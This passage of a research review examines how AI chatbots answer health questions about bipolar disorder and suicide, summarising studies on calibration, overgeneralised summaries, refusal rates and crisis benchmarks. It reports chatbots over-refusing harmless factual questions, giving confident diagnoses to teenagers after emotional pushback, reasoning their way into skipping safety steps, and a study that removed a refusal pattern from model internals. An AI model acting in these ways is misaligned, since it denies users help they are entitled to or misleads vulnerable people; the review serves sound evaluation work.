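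This suggests that GPT-6-astra can often spot an overclaim when asked to check for one. None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish the paragraph, and a student who asks why people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide isn't asking for a check either. GPT-6-astra did add some when it wrote from a list of results with no mention of review, so it may also hedge its answers to students. Those caveats would help only if they were attached to the doubtful claims, because a student can't tell from "research is ongoing" at the end of a reply that the sentence about serotonin is the doubtful one.

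### Whether confident wording means a likely answer

A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities the model computes for its possible answers were the best calibrated. Agreement between repeated attempts at the same question ranked second, and the model's wording, such as "probably" or "certainly", ranked third. Percentages that the model stated in its reply were the worst calibrated.

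The chatbot's calculation therefore contains some information about uncertainty that its written answer leaves out. Students see only the answer, and if they asked the chatbot how sure it was as a percentage, they would get the least reliable of the four measures. Calibration was also worse in the other languages than in English.

Models have trouble putting uncertainty into words even when they are given the numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated predictions about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs and other events. For each prediction, the models chose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for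 higher numbers. They did worse on certainty than on likelihood. The problem remained when the models were given the key statistics and did not have to estimate them.

Most of the nine models were small, and GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one, so larger models may do better. The scoring also penalised models for leaving some phrases unused. Still, the results for certainty are relevant to the bipolar question, because a good answer has to separate the size of the risk from how well researchers know it.

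One possible reason chatbots sound more certain than the evidence allows is that they reproduce the confidence of the text they were trained on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites experiments that suggest this.

### Summaries that claim more than their source

A chatbot that searches the web has newer sources to work from, but it still has to report them faithfully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific texts they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, changed a past result into a present-tense truth, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The newer models produced many more:

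| Model | Generalised summaries out of 100, simple request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Three of the four models in the table that were told not to introduce inaccuracies did worse with that instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the margin was narrow for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalised summaries to ChatGPT-4.5's 41. Only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

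On 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in summaries that specialists had written for doctors. A large and careful trial may justify a generalised conclusion, and the study did not judge whether each one was justified.

It also did not count how often a model presented an association as a cause, as the serotonin sentence does, but one of its published examples shows this happening. The abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded this as a change of tense, but a reader would take it as a promise that changing a habit will reduce the risk. The same rewording would present a risk factor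 for suicide as a cause.

Researchers' writing may be changing in a similar way. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as common. This pattern is consistent with models removing caution as they edit, but word counts can't show who or what made the changes.

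### Tests on bipolar disorder and other health topics

*Quality and readability of AI-generated information on bipolar disorder* (Karakaya, 2026) comes closest to testing the bipolar question. Karakaya used Google Trends data on what people search for about the illness to write 20 questions, including "What is lithium?" and "What triggers a manic episode?" On 23 October 2025, he asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each question three times, in a new conversation each time, and collected 180 replies.

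A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist scored the replies with EQIP, a 20-item checklist for written patient information. Each item earned one point, half a point or none, and the final score was the total points as a percentage of the number of items that applied. The average was 59.9%, which Karakaya describes as moderate quality. DeepSeek averaged 64.7%, Gemini 60.3% and ChatGPT 54.7%.

The two raters often disagreed. Their agreement on total scores was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical scoring, and on a few items they agreed no better than chance. The checklist was designed for leaflets, and several items, such as those on layout, make little sense for a chat reply. Both problems make the ranking of the three chatbots by average score less reliable.

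The three chatbots' replies had average reading levels from grade 11.7 for DeepSeek to 13.1 for ChatGPT, roughly the last two years of American high school and the first year of university. Health educators usually recommend sixth to eighth grade. The readability formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so unavoidable terms such as "hypomania" raise the grade. A 14-year-old would probably still find the replies hard to read, and may find it easier to copy a paragraph than to notice what is wrong with it.

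Karakaya's results do not show whether chatbots explain mental illness with more certainty than the evidence allows. None of the 20 questions was about suicide, and the checklist does not measure whether a statement is true. The question "What triggers a manic episode?" is about causes, but a clear, well-organised reply could score highly even if it presented a weak association as a proven trigger. Karakaya acknowledges that the study did not assess accuracy or safety, and did not record which version of each model produced the replies.

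Nicholas Tiller and colleagues assessed chatbots' accuracy, though not on mental health. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that in February 2025 they put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone towards an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. The chatbots consistently answered with confidence and few caveats, and none produced a fully accurate list of references.

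The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so half is probably too high for ordinary use. The models were also old. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Of the 49 answers that make up the 19.6%, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which don't specify what the answer should include. "Why do people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide?" is also open-ended, so this finding is still relevant to it.

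Chatbots do much better on some subjects. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, a study of information for young adults, all four chatbots gave accurate statistics and real references, although some links were broken or irrelevant. Vaccines were also among the topics chatbots handled best in Tiller's audit. Public health bodies have published a lot of consistent material about vaccines, so the most common statement online is often correct. The most common statement is less often correct for the causes of suicide in bipolar disorder, where even journal articles disagree about basic figures.

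Diagnosis is the only area of psychiatry in these tests where researchers measured correctness. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that Karthik Sarma and colleagues gave GPT models 93 case descriptions from a psychiatric textbook. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in about 77% of cases, but only about 40% of all the diagnoses it offered were correct. When the researchers made the models answer yes-or-no questions from an expert decision tree, the share of offered diagnoses that were correct rose to about 65%, but the models missed slightly more of the true ones.

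Whether this counts as overconfidence depends on how the reader interprets the list. Doctors also consider several diagnoses before ruling most of them out, and the prompt asked for the most likely ones. A student who types in a friend's symptoms and gets three disorders might not realise that they are alternatives. Sarma expects worse results with real patients, who describe their symptoms less clearly than a textbook does.

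### How chemical explanations affect readers

The research on readers concerns depression, and it finds both a benefit and several drawbacks. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Kvaale and colleagues, which found that biological and genetic explanations can reduce blame. A student who has been told to pull herself together may be relieved to read that she has an illness. The same meta-analysis also linked these explanations to more stigma towards people with mental health conditions.

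Other studies link the chemical imbalance explanation to lower expectations of recovery, but not all of them show cause and effect. Among 279 patients in an intensive treatment programme, those who believed more strongly in a chemical imbalance had also been in psychiatric hospital more often. People with a long history of illness may expect a slower recovery because of that history, whatever they believe about brain chemistry. Studies that give people the explanation and then measure their attitudes are more informative. One of these, by Kemp and colleagues in 2014, suggested that the explanation can shift people's preferences from talking therapy towards medication. For most people with depression the two work about equally well, so the explanation could put someone off a treatment that would have helped.

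None of these studies tested explanations of suicide risk, where lower expectations of recovery would probably matter more because a reader in a depressive episode may already feel hopeless. A chatbot can relieve blame without the serotonin claim by saying that bipolar disorder is an illness nobody chooses, that researchers have not settled how it raises the risk of suicide, and that treatment helps.

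It is hard to predict how much a chatbot's explanation would influence a student. Schroder and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at three American universities in 2022 and 2023, and 73% of those who passed an attention check had heard that a chemical imbalance causes depression. The classroom was the most common source, followed by the internet and other media. Only hearing it from a doctor, therapist or other health professional predicted how strongly students believed it. Those students rated their belief about half a point higher on a four-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and family history. Students who had heard it online believed it no more than others did.

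That could mean students discount what they read on a screen, and would discount a chatbot's explanation too. But a chatbot answers the student's own question fluently and personally, which is more like a conversation with a doctor than an advertisement. ChatGPT came out during the survey, which did not ask about chatbots as a separate source.

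## How do chatbots answer factual questions about suicide?

Chatbots have often refused to discuss suicide at all. Most researchers have measured whether chatbots answer questions about it, not whether the answers are correct. General-purpose chatbots now answer almost every request for basic statistics about suicide, but they are much less predictable when a question could come from either a student writing about prevention or someone in danger.

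### The original test

Most of the evidence comes from 30 questions that Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND published in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Thirteen clinicians rated how much harm a direct answer to each question could do, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Questions rated very low risk are about statistics and policy, while those rated very high risk are requests for information that someone could use to harm themselves.

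In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. They coded each of the 9,000 replies as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, general safety messages and replies that only redirected the user to a crisis line counted as not direct.

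The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and that neither they nor Gemini ever answered a very-high-risk question. Gemini answered the very-low-risk questions only a quarter of the time, so a student using it would usually not have gotten even a basic statistic. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025).

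In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), McBain called the chatbots' refusals to answer the highest-risk questions "quite reassuring". But the chatbots were also reluctant to answer some low-risk questions about where to find help, which seems to protect no one.

The study did not rate the quality of the answers. A reply that gave the Danish figures with their source would count as direct, but so would the constructed reply about bipolar disorder, with its undated "20%" and its sentence about serotonin. The three models are also out of date, since their makers have replaced them.

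### The same questions in 2026

Two teams have since put the 30 questions to newer models. McBain also worked on the larger study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, the researchers collected 30,000 replies from GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. Half came from the consumer websites that students use, and half came through each model's application programming interface (API), which developers use to build the model into their own products.

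*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, using only the API. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The table shows the percentage of replies that were direct. The columns for Cantor and colleagues combine all five of their models.

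| Risk level | Number of questions | Cantor and colleagues: websites | Cantor and colleagues: API | Stamatis and colleagues: GPT-5 versions | Stamatis and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash | Stamatis and colleagues: Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 5 |
| Low | 5 | 98 | 100 | 89 to 93 | 65 | 27 |
| Medium | 10 | 71 | 87 | 62 to 69 | 13 | 18 |
| High | 5 | 48 | 80 | 34 to 79 | 0 | 0 |
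| Very high | 6 | 5 | 25 | 0 to 14 | 0 | 0 |

On the websites, all but 19 of the 2,000 replies to very-low-risk questions were direct, and 14 of those 19 were Grok's replies to a single question. None of the 30 questions mentions bipolar disorder or any other mental illness. The closest is a low-risk question about what commonly precedes suicide, which all five models answered every time, on the website and through the API. A student who asks one of these chatbots why people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide will very probably get an answer.

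Most of the websites now also answer questions about where to find help. When the researchers asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, four of the five gave a direct answer at least 98 times in 100. Grok did so 53 times. Some of its other 47 replies may have been useful, because the coding suits this kind of question poorly. In one example that Cantor and colleagues published, a reply coded as not direct declined to give advice but named an organisation that could help.

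The two studies got very different results for Gemini 3 Flash. Through the API, Cantor and colleagues got direct answers to 100% of the very-low-risk questions and 81% of the medium-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues got 53% and 13%, although they used the same questions and a nearly identical set-up. Both teams had a language model code the replies, but with different instructions, so they may have counted different replies as direct. Google may also have changed the model between the tests. Either way, a difference between two chatbots is more trustworthy when both were tested in the same study.

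Cantor and colleagues checked their judge against human coders. The two agreed on 289 of 300 replies, and agreement was lowest on the high-risk questions, at 90%.

Ash almost never answered very-low-risk questions directly, which shows that a low rate of direct answers doesn't necessarily mean a chatbot is safe. Stamatis and colleagues say that a chatbot replying less directly might call the question important and ask what prompted it. That could help a student who is in trouble and has told nobody, but not one who needs a statistic quickly. The researchers accept that Ash's low rate could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and suggest that clinicians judge which replies were appropriate.

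Chatbots gave direct replies to very-high-risk questions 5% of the time on their websites and 25% of the time through the API, which developers use to connect to the models. Cantor and colleagues attribute much of the difference to safeguards that companies add to their websites, such as system prompts and filters. The original study also used APIs, and its three models answered none of these questions. The newer ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models together answered about 21% of them through the API, so adding Grok and Llama does not explain the increase.

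A school that buys a homework chatbot from a small vendor may be getting a model through the API, without the safeguards on the model developer's own website. The researchers used no system prompt, so their API figures are close to a worst case. They expect products with their own instructions to fall somewhere between the API and website figures.

The researchers also counted referrals, but only in direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions. On the websites, 74% of those answers included one. The study gives no figure for low-risk questions, so it cannot show how often a student who asks for a statistic is also referred to human help. The researchers did not check whether the statistics were correct. They switched off memory and sent every question in a new conversation, so a student with a long chat history might get different replies.

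### Earlier replies to worried teenagers and people at risk

Two older studies looked at what the replies contained, though neither used questions like the bipolar one. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell (2025) used messages from an imaginary teenager about a suicidal friend. Campbell made the wording casual and a little vague because adolescents often describe their own troubles as a friend's. In one message, the teenager asked a factual question about which signs would show that the friend was serious, but the teenager had begun the conversation by disclosing a friend's suicide attempt.

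The first phase, in March 2023, covered ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google Bard. The second, in August 2024, covered the same products (Bing Chat was now called Copilot, and Bard was called Gemini) as well as Claude 2, Grok 2, Mistral and Meta AI. Two trained school counsellors coded the replies.

All three chatbots gave a suicide hotline number in 2023, but only Bing Chat gave 988, the US crisis line. In 2024 six of the seven gave 988, according to the study's table, which records none for Meta AI. (The count in the study's text is all seven.) All seven chatbots in 2024 also addressed how dangerous the friend's situation might be, which none had done in 2023.

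Replies also generally became longer. ChatGPT's grew from a total of 500 words to 2,198, and Copilot's from 406 to 990. Some of this growth came from two questions the researchers added in the second phase. Gemini's total fell from 606 words to 461 despite the extra questions.

Campbell concludes that the replies also became more accurate. The published coding only partly supports this, because it records whether a reply was calm, non-judgemental and well supplied with resources, but not whether its statements were true. The clearest improvement is in the hotline numbers. This may be because Congress designated 988 in 2020, so models could not have learned the number from text written before then. There was also a new problem in 2024, when Copilot attached an unrequested image depicting a suicide to one of its replies.

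In *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result. Only 4% of chatbot replies contained evidence-based suicide prevention content, a finding that Zuromski and colleagues cite in their review. Between February and May 2024, Van Meter and colleagues entered each of ten queries three times into ChatGPT 3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Bing Copilot. Two clinical psychologists coded the 150 replies.

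Six of the chatbots' replies (4%) included something from an established intervention, such as advice to make a safety plan, in which a person lists their triggers and ways of coping. Most replies (79%) were supportive in tone, but only 24% gave a crisis line number. Gemini gave 29 of the 36 replies with a number, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 never gave one in 90 attempts. Those two typically apologised, said they could not help, and suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted. Eight replies contained harmful content, all from Copilot and mostly in its links.

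The researchers took their queries from popular search terms and from real searches by people who later went to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the 4% figure does not describe replies to homework. Most of the queries would worry a clinician, and a student writing an essay would have little reason to type them. A factual question about bipolar disorder might not call for a safety plan anyway. The study is more useful as evidence of how cautious chatbots were in early 2024, even towards people who badly needed more help than an apology.

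One GPT-4 tool in the study was an institutional version set up to protect health information. It was the only tool that gave identical replies every time, and it answered almost every query with the same apology. A university that licenses a chatbot for its students should therefore test the licensed version, because it may behave differently from the public one.

### When a chatbot refuses an honest question

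Over-refusal means declining to answer a harmless question because it touches a sensitive subject. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests by Röttger and colleagues, published in 2024, in which many chatbots refused to answer even "What is suicide?" Van Meter and colleagues suggest a legal motive for such caution. In the United States, search engines have immunity for content that other people publish, but a company whose chatbot writes the reply could be liable if that reply causes harm. A company worried about this liability has more reason to prevent one dangerous answer than thousands of unhelpful refusals.

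The 2026 results suggest that the largest chatbots have mostly stopped refusing basic factual questions. Over-refusal now seems more likely with medium-risk questions, some of which a public health student might reasonably ask. One is only a request for a national statistic. In tests by Cantor and colleagues, the rate of direct answers to that question ranged from 2% on one website to 100% on two others.

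Some refusals at this level may be justified because a direct answer could harm some of the people who ask. According to Zuromski and colleagues, presenting a question as academic can change what a chatbot will answer.

Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. A student asking for coursework loses time and may conclude that suicide is not a permitted subject. A student asking out of private worry may take the refusal personally and not ask anyone else. Others will turn to a search engine, which is not obviously safer, since Van Meter and colleagues found in earlier work that search engines applied their protections inconsistently and sometimes returned harmful links.

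In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) investigated why models refuse people who need support. They gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The small model Phi-4-mini refused or deflected between 21% and 28% of them, depending on the collection of posts. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini for 3% to 7%. The other five, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, rarely refused.

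Goel and colleagues then examined the internal calculations of six models that are open to inspection. As a model processes a message, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over ordinary harmful requests, then subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a pattern associated with refusal. They left out every request about suicide or self-harm, so the pattern reflected only the model's general tendency to refuse.

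In the two models that refused most, this general pattern also predicted which posts about suicide or self-harm they would refuse. In a random pair of one refused post and one answered post, the pattern was stronger in the refused post 73% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers removed the pattern from the models' calculations, both models outright refused fewer than 1% of these posts. Removing a random pattern instead made little difference. This is good evidence that a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests can also cause models to refuse people who are asking for support.

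The study tested disclosures, not factual questions. The same mechanism could plausibly make a chatbot refuse a question about suicide statistics, which shares some vocabulary with a dangerous request, but nobody appears to have tested this. The two models with the clearest spillover are also much smaller than those behind the main consumer chatbots, which may refuse for different reasons.

Removing the refusal pattern did not make the replies better. A second language model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one problem rose in five of six comparisons, including from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini's replies to Reddit posts.

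The models did better with instructions, written with clinicians, on how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and point to support. Problem replies became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most also refused less. Goel and colleagues did not try similar instructions for factual questions. Those instructions would need to cover which figures to trust as well as how to treat the person asking.

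## Do chatbots notice that a student may be at risk and point to help?

General-purpose chatbots now usually recognise open distress and suggest some kind of help, but they often leave out the specific step that clinicians wanted. They do much worse when a teenager only hints at being at risk. The most detailed evidence comes from DistressBench and SAFE-Teen, two tests published in late 2026 that both use invented conversations.

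### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others. The user is under 18 in 209 of the conversations.

Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things a good reply should do. A clinician weighted each item from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. Three language models then judged whether the reply met each item, and the majority verdict counted. The score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items.

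Suppose a student writes, "I was diagnosed with bipolar last month and I don't see the point any more." The chatbot answers kindly, says it is worried that the student may be thinking about suicide, suggests putting the books away and eating something, and advises talking to "a professional". A short invented rubric for this conversation might look like this:

| What the reply should do | Weight | Met? |
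|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the student may be thinking about suicide | 15 | Yes |
| Respond warmly, without lecturing | 10 | Yes |
| Give the 988 crisis line and encourage the student to contact it | 18 | No |
| Suggest something that could make the next hour easier | 5 | Yes |
| Say that the chatbot is not a clinician | 2 | No |

The reply scores (15 + 10 + 5) ÷ 50, or 60%. Adding the crisis line would raise the score to 96%. Real rubrics have 6 to 20 items.

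The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, and the lowest score was 41.2%, for Llama 4 Maverick. Reference replies by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but a language model drafted most of them and the clinicians revised them with the rubric in front of them, so this score is not a fair measure of how well a clinician would do unaided. It does show that a reply can meet nearly every item. The median model met every item in only 2.3% of conversations.

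Muse Spark leads partly because it writes more. Its median reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it dropped to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. They think the adjustment is too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. But the scoring doesn't penalize length, and a student in distress may not read such a long reply.

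The scores by item type are more informative than the totals. The last column gives the highest score any model achieved on each type.

| Kind of item | Median model | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responding with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
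| Offering steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models are good at avoiding harmful or condescending replies but weaker at doing something useful. The 8.3% matters less than it seems to because disclaimers make up only about 5% of the total weight. The drafting model automatically put a disclaimer item into every rubric, and the clinicians then greatly reduced its weight.

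### The recognition-action gap

The recognition-action gap is how often a chatbot that recognises a crisis leaves out a step towards help that clinicians asked for. Rein and colleagues counted 36,337 conversations in which a model met every item about recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model missed at least one item about resources. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. The invented reply above would count towards the gap because it recognised the danger but did not give the crisis line.

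The gap covers a third of these conversations, but the model still pointed most of the users in it to help. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap. The model had suggested some route to human help at some point in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. The final reply offered no route to help in 18%, and the model offered none at any point in 5.5%. If the same shares hold across the whole gap, the final reply offered no route to help in about 6% of all the conversations where the model had recognised the crisis, and the model offered none at any point in about 2%.

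DistressBench scores only the final reply, which makes the gap somewhat larger. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it in its final reply, though a user could still scroll up and find it. But in 8% of the sample, the user got either no route to help or one that did not fit the risk, such as general advice to see a therapist when the danger was immediate.

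The models don't seem to leave out these steps simply because they can't include them. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies beside a clinician's reply that met an item they had missed. Without knowing who wrote which reply, the models usually preferred their own. Once told what the item was, they could generally pick out the reply that met it. Such cases made up 85% of the weight that the models had lost. When asked to explain their preference, the models explicitly defended leaving out the resources in 39.4% of cases. Their preference was partly about style, because they chose the alternative more often when another model had written it (34.0%) than when the clinician had (10.4%).

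Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the researchers. Its replies were empty 34.2% of the time when users were becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of the time when users were planning suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 returned empty messages in 1.7% of attempts. The researchers used the API, so the consumer app may behave differently.

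Scores were almost the same for users under 18 (70.7%) as for adults (71.0%). But the rubrics for younger users did not require different resources, so this result does not show that the replies suited a teenager.

### Telling the chatbot that the user is a teenager

The second test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers only teenagers. Twelve American clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, covering immediate dangers such as suicide risk and abuse, medical and mental health advice, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The researchers expanded these into 983 variants that changed the teenager's behaviour but kept their circumstances the same. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one variant and refuse in another.

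The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, play the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. They ran the conversations with and without a system prompt based on OpenAI's principles for users under 18. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

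Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the chatbots on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied. They failed 43.3% of the time without the prompt and 24.9% of the time with it. All 18 chatbots improved. With the prompt, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 on its highest reasoning setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These rates are higher than the chance of failure in any one conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's roughly nine variants. When the researchers compared individual conversations in which the teenager accepted or declined help, failure rates were 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it.

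The prompt reduced some failures far more than others. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies still met that criterion only partly. Failures on help with substance misuse fell from 56% to 22%. But failures on indirect suicide risk, where the teenager shows risk factors without mentioning suicide, stayed at 52%. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, chatbots failed to check for suicidal intent and injury about 75% of the time, with or without the prompt.

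The 52% is based on fairly few scenarios. Without the prompt, the criterion applied in 435 combinations of a chatbot and a scenario, or about 24 scenarios per chatbot. A different set of scenarios could easily have given a figure several points higher or lower. Still, the results show no sign that the prompt helped. Mock and colleagues suggest that it worked better at reducing behaviour it explicitly discouraged than at helping chatbots recognise a hidden risk. Schools and vendors can't count on a similar prompt to make a homework chatbot notice students who only hint at their distress.

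Zuromski and colleagues describe tests by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, that found a similar weakness. Chatbots had become much better at responding when a simulated teenager stated suicidal thoughts directly, but they still struggled when the warning signs were spread over several messages.

Chatbots also often diagnosed teenagers. Even with the prompt, they failed the criterion on diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time and the one on physical conditions 66% of the time. A student who starts with the bipolar question could easily go on to ask, "Do you think I have it?" A confident answer could frighten a student who does not have the illness or discourage one who needs an assessment from getting it.

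### When a teenager pushes back or turns down help

SAFE-Teen can isolate the effect of the teenager's behaviour because the researchers copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy differently. In one copy, the teenager accepted the chatbot's limit, such as its refusal to give a diagnosis. In another, the teenager kept asking and used emotional pressure.

When users pushed back, the chatbots' failure rate on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the teenager prompt and by 9.9 points with it. The prompt helped more on substance misuse, where it cut the rise from 11.9 points to 4.0.

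In one of the published conversations, a simulated 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them, and asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The chatbot, which did not have the teenager prompt, first says it cannot diagnose anyone and suggests ways to raise the nightmares with the teenager's therapist. The teenager does not want to involve anyone else and complains of being sent away. After several more requests, the chatbot says that PTSD, or something very close to it, is likely. Each reply sounds considerate, but the teenager ends up with a diagnosis from a chatbot and less reason to talk to the therapist.

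When the user turned down outside help, by contrast, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. The rise without the prompt occurred in 17 of the 18 chatbots. The difference the prompt made is probably the strongest argument for telling a chatbot that its user is a teenager. Most young people who take their troubles to a chatbot have told nobody about it, so many may well refuse when it suggests talking to a parent.

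### Noticing a risk without planning a response

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they reply. This reasoning was saved for nine of the chatbots in SAFE-Teen, and Mock and colleagues used a language model to examine it at the point where a safety criterion first applied.

When the model's reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk, 58% failed if it did not plan every step the criterion required, and 14% failed if it planned them all. Models may identify the risk more often in easier cases, so this comparison does not prove that planning improved the replies. The results fit the recognition-action gap in DistressBench, where models also recognised a crisis but left out part of the response.

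In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but included a decision to skip or delay a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused. For example, one model reasoned that it would not push resources because the user did not want to tell or call anyone. Of these replies, 68% failed. There is some reason for caution, since a teenager who feels pressed may close the chat, but a chatbot can respect a refusal and still leave a phone number for later.

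The reasoning also helps explain why chatbots miss hints. The models almost always mentioned the important details but did not always treat them as warning signs. When a teenager's opening message in a scenario contained a detail that clinicians had marked as important, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to a risk 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. After the teenager had disclosed a detail in full, the share treated as a concern rose to 89%. These percentages are approximate because written reasoning can leave out some of what produced a reply.

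### Vague referrals and wrong numbers

In earlier tests, chatbots encouraged people to seek help far more reliably than they said where to find it. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients and assess the replies. The clients revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

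Judd and colleagues tested a single open model, OLMo-2-32b. The odds that it gave a specific resource were about 40 times as high after a client mentioned a past suicide attempt as after one expressed hopelessness. A student who said only that things will never get better would therefore have been much less likely to get a resource. The model invited the client to keep talking in 14% of replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. Because the study tested only one model, its exact rates may not apply to the chatbots most students use.

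A smaller test of six better-known models had similar results. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini always encouraged the user to seek help. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), scores for giving specific resources ranged from 0 for Grok to 0.83 for DeepSeek. The researchers assessed only 30 replies per model, and many of the prompts were about violence, abuse or psychosis, not suicide.

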